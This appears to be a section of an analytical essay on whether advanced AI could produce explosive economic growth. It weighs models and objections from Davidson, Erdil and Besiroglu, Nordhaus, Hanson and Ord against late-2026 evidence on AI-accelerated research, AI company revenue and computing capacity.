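### How likely the models make it

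Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and offers three arguments that advanced AI could cause it by 2100. The first is that AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. The second is that growth also tends to become explosive in models designed to explain steady modern growth, once capital can replace labour. The third is the argument from ignorance, which doesn't depend on a theory of why growth sped up before.

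Davidson illustrates the last argument with the dates when growth in world product first passed certain levels: 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% around the middle of the twentieth century. It didn't, so the pattern is useless for dating the next change, though it does support the claim that growth can change a great deal.

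Davidson also reports a survey in which every economist thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the economists were given data only for the twentieth century, weren't asked about AI, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers are a reasonable forecast for a world in which AI remains an ordinary technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all economic tasks.

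| Objection | Main reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The restrictions would have to last for decades, probably worldwide | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | It would probably take 30–40 years at most | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
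| Statistics miss the growth | Past output figures have had little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research becomes much harder | AI workers could multiply without better technology | Very unlikely |
| People prefer services from other people | Other output could still rise many times over | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | Very unlikely |
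| The laws of physics limit growth | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given such AI, and that anyone who puts it below 20% is too confident. They report Davidson's estimate as 30%. These figures are judgements rather than results, because the models describe economies unlike any that economists have observed. The objections are also related, because if intelligence is less useful than the models assume, automation will be less profitable, companies will invest less in it, and governments will give up less by restricting it.

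### Tasks that stay scarce

A task that AI can't do becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among ten tasks that a product requires in fixed proportions. If AI takes over nine of them at no cost, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth. Output would rise tenfold, an enormous increase, before the tenth task kept it from rising further.

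Doing more of one task usually makes up partly for doing less of another. Under a fairly cautious assumption about how easily tasks can substitute for each other, Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating 90% of them raises output a hundredfold. If AI can do only 75% of tasks and they are even harder to substitute, output rises eightfold. Growth would average at least 30% a year if the eightfold rise took no more than about eight years, or the hundredfold rise no more than about 17.

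Neither case would be a growth mode in Hanson's sense, because growth would slow again once AI had taken over the tasks it could do. But a hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings, close to the 7.6 that Hanson counts for the whole farming era, so people living through it would have little reason to care about the distinction.

These figures assume unlimited AI labour for every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that all the world's computers at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. They also have no good evidence about what share of tasks people would still do.

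Bottlenecks could also keep growth looking normal for decades before it becomes explosive. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year, with the same flexibility as in the hundredfold case. Output grows by 2% in the first year, by 4% when half the tasks are left, and by 23% when a tenth are left. Automating the last tasks adds the most to growth because those tasks are holding back all the others.

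The Foundation for American Innovation objects that demand could also limit growth. Machines can already pour coffee, but people still pay baristas in Washington several times the average Indian wage to do it. As some goods become cheap, customers spend more on whatever still takes human time. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) finds a weak version of this effect in American spending since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of budgets, which lowered growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This small drag could grow if AI made most goods nearly free, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would intrinsically prefer a human for only 5–10% of current tasks.

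### Sensitivity to exact values

The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that explosive growth simply follows from the assumptions, since a tiny change in the assumed returns can turn hyperbolic growth into fading growth. It expects returns to research to fall towards zero, since American research productivity has halved about every 13 years. It also doubts that increasing returns in one industry carry over to the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that gets better at making pizza eventually runs out of people who want more, and its recipes don't help anyone make hamburgers.

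Erdil and Besiroglu have already allowed for falling research productivity, because the 25% figure comes from the same study that measured the decline. If returns to research fell to zero, growth would stop accelerating, but companies could still multiply AI workers, and output could grow exponentially at a high rate. The objection about whole economies is harder to answer because economists have little evidence on how far ideas from one industry help another.

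Davidson argues that the complaint about exact values applies instead to steady exponential growth, which requires a parameter to have exactly the right value. Economists have struggled for decades to explain why it would. One explanation is that the number of researchers has grown exponentially along with the population. Davidson puts about 75% probability on this explanation, which implies that growth will slow this century as population growth does. Another, from a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, is that new firms keep entering and spread research just thinly enough to keep growth steady. But the model also implies that banning new firms would make output infinite within a finite time, which is hard to believe.

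So the objection weakens the case for hyperbolic growth but doesn't support a forecast of 2% or 3% growth forever. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, for a limited time, but struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30% a year.

### Why electricity and computers didn't do it

Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since around 1900. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers arrived during that time without raising the rate for long. If AI has a similar effect, it will probably help keep growth at about 2%.

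Nordhaus uses pilots to explain the difference between making workers more productive and replacing them. When an airline goes from two pilots per plane to one, each pilot's productivity doubles. When a drone flies with no pilot, output no longer depends on pilots. Electricity and computers made workers more productive but still required them, so the supply of workers continued to limit output. For the same reason, Nordhaus questions the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that computers would be able to do anything a person can do but wouldn't greatly accelerate productivity. Nordhaus thinks that if the first part comes true, the second is probably wrong.

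This is a good reason to treat full automation differently from electricity, but a much weaker reason to treat today's AI differently, since it still needs people for most physical work and much else.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs that the change had already begun. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, the economy relies on it more and more, and growth accelerates. If it doesn't, even free computing eventually stops raising growth, because people still need things computing can't provide, such as food. In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and replacement is fairly easy. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

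Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data. For the tests with positive results, he projected when growth would reach 20% a year.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result | Growth reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Too close to the dividing line to tell | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
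| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | Around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers has fallen recently | Positive | In more than 100 years |
| Hidden productivity gains appear in other industries | No broad sign of them | Negative | – |

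The results count strongly against the claim that computers had started a new growth mode by 2015. They are weaker evidence about what will happen later, because the data end before the first large language models. The two projected dates also come from straight lines, although the model predicts a curve that stays nearly flat for decades and then rises sharply. And the test of how easily capital replaces labour is based on past machines, most of which couldn't do what workers did, so AI that could do any job would change the result.

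Nordhaus hoped the tests would be repeated over time to track progress. World economic growth is a rough guide to how the productivity test might turn out now, and the IMF's estimate of 3.1% for 2026 shows no acceleration.

### Land, energy and law

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches Earth as people use, and that people have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable land. So even if every extra unit of output needed as much land and energy as today's, output could grow roughly a hundredfold. At 30% a year, that would take about 17 years. Technology could raise this limit. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers, though the energy needed to make steel or grow wheat hasn't fallen nearly as much.

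They also estimate the risk of an unexpected bottleneck from history. Growth sped up about 30-fold from the farming era until slowing population growth stopped the acceleration. From one stop over that range, they calculate a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold again. They settle on a much lower figure, partly because returns to labour and capital today seem well above the break-even exponent of 0.68. They also argue that multiplying AI workers could still produce explosive growth for some time even with a bottleneck, though that would support a burst of growth rather than a lasting new mode.

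Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, though people smuggled out both. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it at home. The smuggling is evidence that it is hard to stop other countries from getting a useful technology, but it is weak evidence about whether countries would agree to limit one they all feared.

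### Doubling in weeks or in years

None of this theory was designed to test Hanson's forecast that the next mode would double the economy about every two weeks. Hanson's own growth model of AI doesn't support that forecast. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth in this 2001 model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing was improving. At 40% a year, the economy would double about every two years.

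Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, which has no technological progress, shows what a two-week doubling would require. In this model, growth depends mainly on the cost of building an AI system that replaces one worker. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the hardware to match it cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by about 30% a year. The table extends their result to other prices. The last column shows how much other capital, such as tools and buildings, each AI worker would have if the economy split its investment between AI workers and other capital to grow as fast as possible.

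| Cost of one AI worker | Economy doubles every | Other capital per AI worker |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 12 years | $64,000 |
| $15,000 | 2.3 years | $6,400 |
| $1,500 | 5.5 months | $640 |
| $150 | 5 weeks | $64 |
| $43 | 2 weeks | $18 |

The average American worker in the data has about $424,000 of capital. In the bottom row, the formula implies that a worker with $18 of tools, vehicles and buildings still produces about 5% as much as that American. There is no reason to trust the formula that far from the data. Even the $15,000 row leaves out robots. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot, about the price of an industrial welding robot, growth would be about 7% a year. The price of computing could also be wrong. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power multiplies that price by ten and puts the economy in the top row.

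Another reason Ord gives to doubt very short doubling times is that each trip around a feedback loop takes time. An AI can rewrite its instructions in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. If each trip takes three months, the system has to improve 90-fold per trip to double every two weeks. Output can approach infinity only if the time per trip shrinks toward zero, which Ord considers very unlikely.

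Ord thinks a more plausible path starts with today's exponential growth in AI ability, speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a faster exponential once each cycle of AI improving AI can't get any shorter, and later levels off. He is describing AI ability rather than output, but the middle of this path looks like a change of growth mode. The new growth rate would depend on the shortest practical length of a cycle, which we can't infer from past speed-up factors.

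Land and energy also matter much more at this speed, because an economy that doubles every two weeks would use up a hundredfold margin in either one in about three months. The fastest growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for a large economy is China's, at around 10% a year over long periods and 15% in the best years. Doubling the best of those rates gives 30%, which seems possible if AI helps build the factories. The models therefore give some support to growth about ten times today's rate, but almost none to a doubling time of weeks.

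### The evidence in late 2026

The clearest sign of a feedback loop comes from AI research itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a November estimate by METR, which put the speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

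METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

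This is decent evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. It doesn't yet show that the process is self-reinforcing, because one doubling of the pace could be a one-off or the first of several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. One uncertain measurement is weak support for that estimate, and several more at regular intervals would be far more informative. Ord's suggestion to require the leading companies to report how long each round of model development takes would also help.

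AI is also a small part of the economy that is growing much faster than the rest, as we would expect before a new growth mode on Hanson's account. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. Later reports show slower growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% from the previous quarter, to $17 billion. That is an annual pace of 4.7-fold, down from about 35-fold the quarter before. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November.

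The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than revenue did in Todd's figures. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each AI worker needed a constant amount of computing power, the number of AI workers could eventually grow at about that rate, compared with around 1% a year for people. The number would then double about every nine months, which is about 20 times longer than the doubling time Hanson predicts.

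None of this has visibly changed world economic growth, which the IMF still puts at a little over 3% a year. That isn't surprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly a thousandth of world product. If AI sales started from that share, quadrupled every year and didn't displace any other output, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 1.2 in the second and nearly 5 in the third. The first increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but the third would raise world growth to about 8%, well above anything in recent decades. Even that could be a burst rather than a new growth mode, because Hanson's definition requires the faster rate to last for several doublings.
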